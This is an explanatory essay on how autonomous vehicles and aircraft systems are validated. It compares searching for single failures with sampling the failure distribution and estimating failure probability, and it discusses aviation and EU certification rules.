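# Sampling the distribution of failures versus finding one worst-case failure in the certification of autonomous systems

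## What does it mean to search for a failure, and to sample from all failures?

Safety validation checks whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft autopilot, behaves safely in the conditions where people will use it. Much of this work happens in simulation, because serious failures are rare and waiting for them on real roads is slow, expensive and dangerous. An engineer can use a simulator to search for any failure, the most severe one or the most probable one. The engineer can also use it to sample many failures, in the proportions in which they would occur in service.

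People who favour sampling from all failures argue that certification, the official decision to let a system into service, requires knowing how likely failure is, which a single failure cannot show. They also argue that a varied set of likely failures is more useful than one extreme failure for improving a system built by machine learning.

### A car, a pedestrian and noisy sensors

A car drives towards a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian walks into its lane. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses this scene to test a simple driving program, called the *system under test*. The program is a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model that brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road. Koren and colleagues admit that it is not very good, because it ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb.

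At each time step, sensors measure the pedestrian's position and velocity with some error, a filter smooths the measurements, and the driving program sets how hard the car brakes or accelerates. The simulator then moves the car and the pedestrian forward by one step. The sensor errors and the pedestrian's changes of pace are the *disturbances*, meaning everything outside the system's control that varies between runs. With one pedestrian, the disturbances are six numbers per step: two for the error in position, two for the error in velocity and two for the pedestrian's acceleration. Koren and colleagues needed at least 100 steps to cover the encounter, so a single run takes a list of at least 600 numbers, written X.

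Some lists of disturbances are far more probable than others. The *nominal distribution*, P0, is a probability model of the disturbances engineers expect in real operation, and P0(x) is its density at a particular list x. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, reused the crosswalk example and gave each of the six disturbances a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance was 0.1 for the sensor errors and the pedestrian's longitudinal acceleration, and 0.01 for lateral acceleration. Large disturbances are therefore much rarer than small ones under this model. Without any disturbance, the car stops and the pedestrian crosses safely.

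P0 is a modelling choice that engineers can base on recorded data or expert judgement. The P0 for the crosswalk is crude because the pedestrian holds a steady course on average, whereas a real person might react to the car or be looking at a phone.

Finally, we need a *safety measure* f, a number that is higher for safer runs. A run counts as a failure when f(X) is at or below a *threshold* γ. In the crosswalk example, f can be the shortest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run, with γ = 0, so that failure means contact. This notation follows *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020).

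Distance is not a suitable score for every requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. To turn this rule into a score, an engineer subtracts 500 from the horizontal separation and 100 from the vertical separation, keeps the larger result at each moment, and takes the lowest of these values over the whole flight. A positive score means the aircraft followed the rule, and a higher score means they did so by a wider margin. Control engineers call such a score the *robustness* of the run.

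The set-up assumes that the list X contains all the randomness in the simulation, so the same x always produces the same run and the same f(x). It also assumes that the engineer may treat the system as a *black box*, running it and recording what happens without any knowledge of its internals. Engineers have little choice but to do this when the system relies on large neural networks.

### Six tasks and what each returns

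Corso and colleagues divide the field into three tasks, falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation, and leave formal verification out of their survey. Worst-case search falls under falsification in their scheme, because it is falsification in which an engineer keeps minimising the safety measure after the first failure. Sampling from the failure distribution appears only as part of probability estimation. All six tasks are worth separating here because they produce different results.

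| Task | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | prove f(x) > γ for every x in a stated set | a proof |
| Falsification | find any x with f(x) ≤ γ | one run |
| Worst-case search | find the x with the lowest f(x) | one run |
| Most likely failure | find the x with the highest P0(x) among those with f(x) ≤ γ | one run |
| Failure probability estimation | p = P(f(X) ≤ γ), with X drawn from P0 | one number |
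| Sampling from the failure distribution | p*(x) = P0(x)/p if f(x) ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise | a set of runs |

*Formal verification* is the most demanding method, but it gives the strongest result. It needs a mathematical model of the system, and it is often unworkable for large systems because it considers every possible execution. The proof also covers only the stated set of conditions. Sinha and colleagues tested a neural network controller for a toy car on a hill, which other researchers had formally verified for a range of starting positions and a starting speed of exactly zero. When they added a tiny random starting speed, the controller missed its target in about 16 runs per million. In the crosswalk example, the normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a proof would first have to put a bound on the sensor errors. The JuliaCon tutorial *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*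 (2025) assumes bounded noise in this way and computes the set of states that two aircraft on a collision course can reach.

*Falsification* searches for a counterexample, a single run that breaks the requirement, without trying to prove that the system always meets it. If the search finds nothing, failures may not exist, or the search may have missed them. One unsolved problem listed in a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the survey is how sure anyone can then be that the system is safe.

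*Worst-case search* looks for the run with the lowest safety measure. The definition doesn't include P0, so the answer can be a run that would practically never happen. The answer also depends heavily on the choice of f. If f is the distance between car and pedestrian, every collision scores zero and ties for worst. An engineer would need another measure, such as the speed at impact, to rank the collisions.

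The definition of the *most likely failure* uses P0 again. Koren and colleagues searched for this failure with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Their program chose the disturbances. It lost points at every time step, and lost more the further the disturbances were from their average. If a run ended without a collision, the program lost another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance left between the car and the pedestrian. The distance penalty guides early attempts, most of which miss. The highest-scoring run is a collision that needs only mildly unusual disturbances. This is only roughly the most likely failure, because the penalty for unusual disturbances approximates the true density.

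*Failure probability estimation* means estimating p, the probability that a run with disturbances from P0 ends in failure. The obvious method, naive Monte Carlo, is to draw many lists of disturbances from P0, run the simulator on each, and calculate the fraction that fail. This is correct but slow. If p is one in a million, a million runs will produce one failure on average.

*Sampling from the failure distribution* means drawing runs from p*, which is P0 with every safe run removed and the probability of each remaining run divided by p, so that the total is again one. This preserves the relative probabilities of the failures, so a failing run that is ten times as probable as another under P0 is still ten times as probable under p*. Samples from p* alone can't be used to work out how often the system fails, because they would look the same whether it failed once in a hundred runs or once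 in a billion.

Importance sampling connects p* and p. It draws runs from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights them to recover the failures' true frequency. Corso and colleagues show that drawing from p* would be ideal because it would give an estimate of p with no sampling error. Engineers can't use p* directly because its formula contains p, the number they want to estimate. Practical methods instead approximate p*, which yields both failures and an estimate of p.

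Failures that happen in a similar way often form groups, called *failure modes*. Delecki and colleagues found several at the crosswalk. In the more likely ones, the pedestrian walks almost normally, and sensor noise leads the car to misjudge the distance or the speed. In others, the pedestrian swerves. In some runs, the car has stopped completely and the pedestrian walks into it. This is a collision by the definition above, though it might be only weak evidence against the driving program.

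### Where the tasks come from

Search and sampling methods have different origins. Falsification developed in control engineering, where by around 2010 researchers had software that minimised the robustness of a formally written requirement. Rare-event simulation comes partly from physics. Sinha and colleagues build their sampler on a 1976 method for estimating free-energy differences and on a way of exploring probability distributions that uses equations from classical mechanics.

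Structural engineers have developed methods for both problems. A reliability index that Michael Hasofer and Niels Lind published in 1974 depends on the "most probable point" of failure, or the most likely failure. Subset simulation, a later method, expresses a tiny failure probability as a product of larger ones and generates samples across the failure region in the process. Software engineers similarly distinguish debug testing, which searches for bugs, from operational testing, which runs a program on the inputs it will receive in use.

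The distinction between search and sampling has become less sharp. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) describes falsification, a search problem, in the language of sampling, as moving probability towards failures. The assurance company DNV combines search and sampling in sequence. Its *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains a procedure from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), by Elizabeth Dietrich and colleagues. To estimate p, the procedure first searches for the region where failures seem to lie, then draws more test runs there, and then corrects for the oversampling.

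### The two-corner example

The crosswalk problem has 600 dimensions and no formula for its failure probability. Sinha and colleagues introduced a much smaller test problem that has an exact answer for every task.

X consists of two numbers, x0 and x1, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, variance one). A run fails when |x0| and x1 are both at least 3. In the notation above, f(x) = −min(|x0|, x1) and γ = −3. On a plot with x0 on the horizontal axis and x1 on the vertical axis, the failures fill the upper left and upper right corners.

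A standard normal variable lies 3 or more from zero, in either direction, with probability 0.0027. It lies at 3 or above with half that probability, 0.00135. The two numbers are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

p = 0.0027 × 0.00135 ≈ 0.0000036

That is about one failure in 274,000 runs. The problem is symmetric, so the failure distribution has two equally probable modes, one at each corner.

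*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example and lists a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ from ten million naive Monte Carlo runs. That is about ten times too high, probably because of a misprint in the exponent. Ten million runs should produce around 36 failures, which gives a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

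The other tasks are easy to solve by hand. Verification over the whole plane is impossible because failures exist. Falsification may return any point in either corner, such as (3.2, 4.1). The most likely failure is the failure point nearest the origin, and (3, 3) and (−3, 3) are tied. A search that returns one of them does not reveal the other.

Worst-case search has no answer until the engineer limits the range of the disturbances, because f keeps falling as x0 and x1 grow. If the limits are −5 and 5, the worst cases are (5, 5) and (−5, 5), and their density under P0 is about nine million times lower than that of the most likely failures. The result depends entirely on the limit, so a limit of 6 would move the worst cases to (6, 6) and (−6, 6).

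Samples from p* are split evenly between the two corners, and most lie near the tips. In roughly two thirds of failures, both |x0| and x1 are below 3.5. Only about one failure in 22 million is as extreme in both coordinates as the worst case at 5.

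## Why does one failure say so little about how safe a system is?

A test that finds one failing run shows that the system can fail, which engineers already know about a system that operates among traffic and people.

### The argument from open environments

The case for measuring how often a system fails, rather than whether it can, has four steps.

1. In an open environment, such as a public road, every useful system fails under some disturbance.
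2. "A failure exists" is therefore true of good systems and bad ones alike.
3. A decision to approve a system has to separate the systems that are safe enough from the ones that are not.
4. The decision therefore needs a measure that differs between them, and the natural one is how often each system fails under P0.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) includes a picture of a car boxed in on all sides by other cars. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle can do nothing to prevent a crash. Any simulator that lets other drivers behave badly enough will produce such a crash, whatever software is driving. Sinha and colleagues conclude that in a setting like city driving, "the mere existence of failures is trivial to demonstrate". They say that verification and falsification give less information than estimation,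 because both return only whether the system meets its specification.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give another argument against a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose an out-of-control truck is bearing down on a driverless car from behind, and the car escapes by running a red light, harming no one. Whether the car behaved correctly depends on how much danger the manoeuvre created for people nearby and whether the written specification forbids it. O'Kelly and colleagues think that any binary definition of correctness will fill up with exceptions like this, many of them matters of personal judgement. They instead use a continuous safety measure f, the shortest time to collision during the run, and ask how often f drops below a threshold γ. Choosing f and γ still takes judgement, but other people can see those two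 choices and dispute them.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) explains this geometrically, treating the safety measure as a landscape over all possible disturbances, with dangerous runs in the valleys. A search for one adversarial case finds the bottom of a valley, but estimating risk requires the whole area below the acceptable level. Each patch of that area must be weighted by its probability under P0, because a wide valley in a region that never occurs in practice adds almost nothing to the risk.

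Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, accept the first step but respond by narrowing the definition of failure. Since nobody can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, they propose to guarantee that it will never *cause* one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules, and they want to prove that the planning software obeys them. Under this definition, the first step is no longer true. The boxed-in car has done nothing wrong, and a good planner may have no failures, so finding even one would be informative.

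They also call the statistical approach naive. By their figures, human driving causes about one death per million hours, and society will probably want machines to be a thousand times better. Showing that on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. That is a strong argument against counting crashes on real roads. It is much weaker as an argument against wanting to know the probability, which engineers can also estimate in simulation. (Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors distrust simulators too, an objection that belongs with the question of how far an estimated p deserves trust.)

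O'Kelly and colleagues reply that ruling out the blameless scenarios leads to logical inconsistencies, a specification that grows combinatorially, and subjective decisions about fault. The reply has some force, but a proof that the planner never causes a crash would still be worth having. A stronger objection is that the proof in the Mobileye proposal covers only planning. For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep a target of one death per billion hours, which they hope to demonstrate with about 100,000 hours of recorded data by relying on sensor subsystems that fail independently. So even under this proposal, approval depends on a failure rate wherever the car has to work from noisy measurements.

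### Two braking systems

An invented example shows why the third and fourth steps matter. Two emergency braking systems are subject to a single disturbance X, a sensor error that follows a standard normal distribution. The safety measure is the gap in metres between the stopped car and the pedestrian, and a negative value means the car overshoots by that distance. Here γ = 0.

- System A: f(X) = 3.72 − X
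- System B: f(X) = 3 × (6.00 − X)

System A fails when the error reaches 3.72 standard deviations, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. System B fails at 6 standard deviations, which has a probability of 1 in a billion. If a fleet of cars meets a million such situations a day, system A would hit about a hundred people a day, and system B would hit about one every three years.

Falsification returns "fails" for both systems. If the engineer allows errors of up to 10, any competent search will find a failing value for each within a few tries. The number of tries depends mainly on the search algorithm and the slope of f, and does not depend on P0.

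Worst-case search ranks the two systems the wrong way round. Both worst cases are at X = 10, where system A overshoots by 6.28 metres and system B by 12, so system B looks more dangerous although it fails 100,000 times less often. A later section covers situations in which the size of the overshoot should count for more than its rarity. But an error of 10 standard deviations has a probability below 10⁻²³, so it is hard to see why it should decide the ranking here.

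Comparing the most likely failures, however, ranks the two systems correctly. The most likely failure is X = 3.72 for system A and X = 6.00 for system B, and a table of the normal distribution gives both failure probabilities exactly from these values.

This exposes a gap in the fourth step. Besides frequency, another graded measure that could separate good systems from bad ones is how unusual the disturbances must be before the system fails, and a single well-chosen failure is enough to provide it. The argument from open environments therefore rules out plain falsification as a basis for approval, but not the other two searches, each of which needs its own test.

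### A worst case with no end

The two-corner example is enough to show the problem with worst-case search. The example's safety measure has no minimum, so the search moves towards infinity, where the probability density approaches zero, and stops only at whatever limit the engineer set.

A worst-case search can also return the same failure after a system has become much safer. Suppose the engineers redesign the system so that it tolerates disturbances up to 4 instead of 3. The safety measure stays the same and γ moves to −4. The failure probability falls by a factor of about 1,800, from 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, but a worst-case search over the same range returns the same point with the same score.

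Real safety measures often have a minimum, and physical limits cap many disturbances. This makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it, because the minimum still tends to lie where P0 is tiny. Human drivers, for example, are physically able to cause a great many crashes that no one will ever see. Norden and colleagues complain that falsification algorithms often return exotic scenarios that give engineers no idea what to fix first. Delecki and colleagues add that these methods tend to converge on a single failure, either the most extreme or the most likely, even when a system can fail in several different ways.

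### Density is not probability

The most likely failure is a better candidate, because P0 is part of its definition. But it is only the point in the failure region with the highest density, which is the probability *per unit of volume* around a point. The probability of failing is the density added up over the entire region. A region with a low peak can still contain a lot of probability if it is large enough. Intuition about this is fairly reliable in one or two dimensions but fails in a hundred.

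The joint density of 100 independent standard normal disturbances is highest at the origin, where every disturbance is zero, but random draws almost never land near it because there is so little volume there. The volume at distance r from the origin grows as r⁹⁹, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2), and their product peaks at a distance of about 10. Almost all draws lie at a distance between 8 and 12.

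Now suppose the system fails whenever the distance from the origin exceeds 12. The most likely failures are the points at distance 12, which are all equally likely. An engineer who has found one of them might estimate the failure probability by drawing a flat boundary through it and counting everything beyond as failure. This gives the probability that a single standard normal variable exceeds 12, about 1.8 × 10⁻³³. The true failure probability is about 0.0026, so the engineer would conclude that the system is safe when it fails about once in every 380 runs.

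The flat boundary captures failures in only one direction, but this system fails in every direction. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) uses this shape as a hard test case in up to eight dimensions, and notes that the error makes the system look safer than it is.

This case is deliberately extreme. The error comes from a boundary that bends around the origin, not from high dimension alone. If a system fails when the *sum* of its 100 disturbances is too large, the boundary is flat, and the estimate from the nearest failure is exact. One failure should therefore be enough for some class of systems, and structural engineers have worked on such systems for half a century.

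### The first-order reliability method

Engineers who design bridges and towers face the same equation for p, and many of them do solve it by finding a single point. The *first-order reliability method*, usually shortened to FORM, goes back to the 1974 index of Hasofer and Lind and to work by Rackwitz and Fiessler in 1978, which *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) cites as its sources. It has four steps:

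1. Transform the disturbances so that they become independent standard normal variables.
2. Search for the failing point nearest the origin, which engineers call the *design point*, and record its distance β.
3. Replace the true boundary between safe and failing runs by the flat plane that touches it at that point.
4. Report p ≈ Φ(−β), where Φ(−β) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −β.

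In the transformed space, the failing point nearest the origin is also the most likely failure, because the standard normal density depends only on distance from the origin and decreases with it. The formula works for a flat boundary in any number of dimensions because the distribution is the same in every direction, so only the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary affects the failure probability.

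*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes FORM as a standard solution in structural reliability, mainly because it needs so little computation. In one comparison in *Adaptive active subspace-based metamodeling for high-dimensional reliability analysis* (Kim, Wang and Song, 2023), FORM needed 43 runs of the structural model and 43 gradients, while naive Monte Carlo needed a million runs. Researchers are still working on design points. *The return of the design points* appeared in an engineering journal in 2024, and *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) cites it.

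When the boundary is close to flat, the distance to it can give a very accurate estimate of the failure probability. The 2023 paper on failure surfaces includes an example in which a mass on springs receives a push of random strength and duration. The plane that best separates the safe runs from the failing ones lies at a distance of 5.54. Φ(−5.54) is within 4 per cent of the probability estimated from ten million runs of importance sampling, which is about one in 60 million.

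### Why one point can dominate

Large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast the chances of rare events shrink, explains this success. If the nearest failure is at distance β, moving a short distance s further out multiplies the density by roughly exp(−βs). When β is large, this factor shrinks so quickly that failures even slightly beyond the nearest one contribute little. Most of the failure probability then lies close to a single point, which simulation researchers call a *dominating point*.

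In *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory*, Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler (2020) prove that, for normally distributed disturbances, the ratio of log p to −β²/2 tends to one as the failures become more extreme. They assume that there is a single nearest failure, that the safety measure changes smoothly around it, and that the failure region does not wrap too far around the origin.

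A statement about logarithms is weaker than it sounds, because a small relative error in log p can be a large factor in p. Tong and colleagues show that FORM is not exact in general even in the limit. To make it so, one has to multiply by a correction for curvature:

p ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ (1 + βkᵢ)^(−1/2)

Each kᵢ is the curvature of the boundary in one direction along it, and a negative value means the boundary bends around the origin. Engineers call this the *second-order reliability method*.

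They tried both versions on a simplified model of tsunamis off Japan, in which an earthquake moves 20 patches of a fault by random amounts and the event of interest is a high average wave near the shore. The second-order estimate agreed with importance sampling down to very small probabilities. The first-order estimate of the factor in front of the exponential remained inaccurate however extreme the waves became. The importance sampler also started from the dominating point, which is the most likely failure, and needed only 100 samples per level of severity. Finding that point was an excellent first step, but a reliable probability required further calculation or sampling.

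The curvature formula also shows why dimension matters in practice. Suppose β = 4 and the boundary bends slightly around the origin, with k = −0.05. In one direction, the bend raises p by only 12 per cent. If the same bend occurs in 99 directions, the corrections multiply and p rises by a factor of about 60,000. For a ball centred on the origin, every bracket is exactly zero and the formula fails, as expected from the example with 100 disturbances.

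### Testing it on the two corners

The two-corner example is a good test of FORM because its failure probability is known. The nearest failures are (3, 3) and (−3, 3), at a distance of β = √18 ≈ 4.24. FORM gives Φ(−4.24) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the true probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimate is fairly good for a method that needs so little computation, and it errs on the safe side. This is partly luck, though, because two mistakes partly cancel. FORM counts everything beyond a diagonal line through (3, 3) as a failure, but the failures there occupy only a right-angled wedge behind that line, so the estimate for that corner is six times too high. FORM then ignores the other corner, which halves the total. An engineer who found both corners and added the two estimates would get a worse answer, 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

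The error also does not shrink as failures become rarer. If both disturbances had to reach 10 instead of 3, the ratio of log p to −β²/2 would fall from 1.39 to 1.06, as the theory predicts, but FORM's estimate would be nine times too high. The curvature correction cannot help, because curvature is undefined at a sharp corner.

We can tell the two kinds of mistake apart in other cases where the answer is known. Delecki and colleagues illustrate their sampler with a single standard normal disturbance that causes failure when it is above 5 or below −5. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) discusses a system that fails when the product of two standard normal disturbances is large, which gives two failure modes with smooth, curved boundaries.

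| How the system fails | β | Φ(−β) | True p | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on springs moves too far | 5.54 | 1.51 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.57 × 10⁻⁸ | Hardly any |
| One disturbance beyond 5, either way (Delecki and colleagues) | 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Second mode left out |
| Product of two disturbances above 6 (Breitung) | 3.46 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Second mode left out, curved boundary |
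| Two corners | 4.24 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Second mode left out, sharp corner |
| Outside a ball in eight dimensions | 6.53 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Failures in every direction |

In Breitung's example, the error is easy to fix by correcting the estimate for each of the two modes for curvature and adding the results. This gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, only 5 per cent below the true value. The approach can therefore handle several failure modes, provided that the engineer has found all of them and the boundary near each one is smooth.

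The conditions are stricter for a single point. The system must have only one failure mode that matters, and the boundary near it must be almost flat. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) sets very similar conditions for its own FORM-based result, which requires a single design point and a boundary that is only mildly non-linear. Many structures meet these conditions, because a beam bends more under more load and the engineer can write down the equations. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of a driving program that brakes, swerves or does nothing depending on a neural network's interpretation of the last few images. The crosswalk car, for example, already had several failure modes in 600 dimensions.

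*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports an argument by Katafygiotis and Zuev that, in very high dimensions, the neighbourhood of the design point may no longer contain most of the failure probability. Nearly all draws in such dimensions lie in a thin shell far from the origin, like the one between 8 and 12 above, and the design point can be much closer to the origin.

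Kim and colleagues found that FORM can greatly underestimate the probability of failure. For a truss of 25 bars with 57 random loads, cross-sections and stiffnesses, FORM estimated a probability of 1.08 × 10⁻⁷, while a million simulations gave 2.61 × 10⁻⁴, about 2,400 times higher. On a mathematical test function, the FORM estimate fell from 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ with 30 variables to 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ with 100, although the true probability stayed between 0.003 and 0.006.

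The flat approximation they blame is probably only part of the explanation. They built the test function so that only four of its variables have much effect. Adding dozens of variables with little effect should hardly move the nearest failure, yet the reported β rose from 3.36 to 5.51. The search seems to have stopped at a point that was not the nearest failure. The same may have happened with the truss, since the published figures don't separate the two causes. Either way, the estimated failure probability is thousands of times too low, and nothing in the FORM output reveals the error.

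### The point that nobody found

Finding the nearest failure is a global search problem, and a search can miss it without any sign of error. Breitung gives an example in which a system fails if one disturbance exceeds 4 or another exceeds 5. Near the origin, the safety measure drops faster as the second disturbance grows, so a method that follows the slope leads to the more distant failure. The nearer failure accounts for 99 per cent of the total failure probability, so an engineer who found only the more distant one would report a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

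Here Breitung is criticising subset simulation, a sampling method, rather than FORM. This mistake can also occur with sampling. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) describes an example in which 77 runs of the standard algorithm never reached the neighbourhood of the design point and gave estimates that were too low, while only 23 runs reached it. Defenders of design points can fairly say that the nearest failure matters even to people who prefer sampling.

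A missing point is also hard to notice from the results. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyses a system with failures in both tails of a distribution, where the engineer knows about only one tail and centres an importance sampler there. The estimate is still correct on average, because very rarely a draw will land in the other tail and receive an enormous weight, but this doesn't happen in any realistic number of runs. The samples all fall around the known point and agree with one another, so the calculated error is small even though the estimate can be far too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that this is the main risk of using such methods on a black box, where the engineer has no equations for working out how many dominating points there are.

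*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) shows that some dominating points are so improbable that a method can leave them out with almost no effect on its estimate. In Breitung's system, missing the failure at 5 would lower the estimate by less than 1 per cent, but missing the one at 4 would lower it by 99 per cent. An engineer who has found only one of the two points can't tell which mistake they have made until they explore the rest of the failure region.

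## Do certification rules ask for a probability of failure?

The case for sampling failures assumes that whoever approves a system needs to know its probability of failure. Certification rules only partly support this assumption. Aviation has a numerical limit, but it doesn't apply to software errors, and the main European rule for driverless vehicles gives a number only in a footnote.

### One in a billion flight hours

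The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1309 covers the systems and equipment of large passenger and cargo aircraft. The manufacturer lists the *failure conditions*, such as losing all the pilots' displays, and grades each one by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, attaches numbers to the grades.

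| Grade | Typical effect | Term in the regulation | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

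In the notation used here, each grade is a threshold γ with its own limit on p. These limits account for severity without a search for the worst case, because a severe failure is acceptable only if it is much rarer than a mild one. The regulation states the limits only in words, and the numbers are in the guidance, which doesn't have the force of law.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They set a limit of one severe accident per ten million flight hours from all system faults combined. Checking the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit. The figure rests on rough guesses,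 but the FAA considers the safety record since then acceptable.

Engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the failure rates of components, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures: a hidden one that is present a thousandth of the time, and another that occurs once in a million flight hours. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. This works only if the failures are independent, so the FAA also wants a separate analysis of common causes, such as a fire that damages both parts.

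Even if a system meets the numerical requirement, generally no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not acceptable if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

An appendix to the guidance contains something like an official P0. It lists probabilities for environmental and operating conditions, which manufacturers can use without further justification, and they can propose others if they have the data. But for conditions that the aircraft is designed to handle, such as flying on instruments in cloud, the FAA usually wants manufacturers to use a probability of 1, even though clouds are sometimes absent.

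The FAA does not require a probability of failure where it sees no way to calculate one. It exempts some escape equipment from the calculation because evacuations vary so much, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers pilot error infeasible to quantify. City traffic is surely at least as varied as an evacuation, so this precedent counts against a purely numerical rule for driverless cars.

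### Why software has no number

Software is subject to 25.1309, although people sometimes say it is exempt. Manufacturers have to consider errors in requirements, design and programming, but they don't calculate a probability for these errors.

The FAA explains that exhaustive testing suits simple systems but is impossible or impractical for complex ones, because nobody can list all their states. For complex systems, it instead accepts *development assurance*, which is evidence that the developers wrote down complete and correct requirements and verified the design against them. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which requires more rigour when an error could have more severe consequences. Developers of an autopilot program that could cause a catastrophe must therefore follow the strictest process, but they do not have to provide a failure rate for the program.

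Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in T hours is exp(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, engineers need a test so long that a program with a higher rate would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night, without a single failure.

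Two papers made this case in 1993. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA stated their conclusion in the title of *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s), which gives even odds for the next t hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another billion is about one in a million.

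Hardware engineers avoid this problem with redundancy, since two independent parts rarely break in the same hour. Strigini's 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, explained why redundancy is harder to rely on with software. A bug, or a gap in what a system has learned, causes a failure nearly every time a particular situation arises, and a second program may fail in that situation too. Nobody knows how many situations would make both programs fail, or how often those situations will occur in traffic.

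The calculation above counts failures in ordinary operation. In simulation, importance sampling can estimate a small p from far fewer runs, but the estimate then depends on P0 and on the simulator. Flying a real aircraft in real weather requires neither, so for simulation the 1993 objection becomes a question of how good the models are.

Strigini still sees a need for numbers, because a goal such as improving road safety is quantitative and someone has to check whether the engineering is likely to achieve it. He and his colleagues propose *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which engineers state only the beliefs they can justify and assume the worst about everything else. For example, if the quality of development gives them 90 per cent confidence that mishaps are extremely rare, a period without mishaps supports roughly 94 per cent confidence that a further period five times as long will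 also be free of them. One vehicle running safely for a year would justify another five vehicle-years, and if those were also safe, the total of six would justify another thirty, but the method can't give a strong guarantee for the whole life of a fleet.

This makes evidence about process and evidence about performance partly interchangeable. An engineer with little initial confidence needs much more testing to reach the same conclusion. Machine learning weakens the evidence about process. Developers who follow DO-178C trace code back to requirements, but nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight in a neural network. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed extending the process approach to training data and training, under the name *learning assurance*. Even so, more of the evidence for a learned component will probably come from its measured performance.

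### What road rules require

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of driverless vehicle before it goes on sale. The main rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), covers vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in car parks. These vehicles must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. This definition compares two rates of harm, so it already contains something like p.

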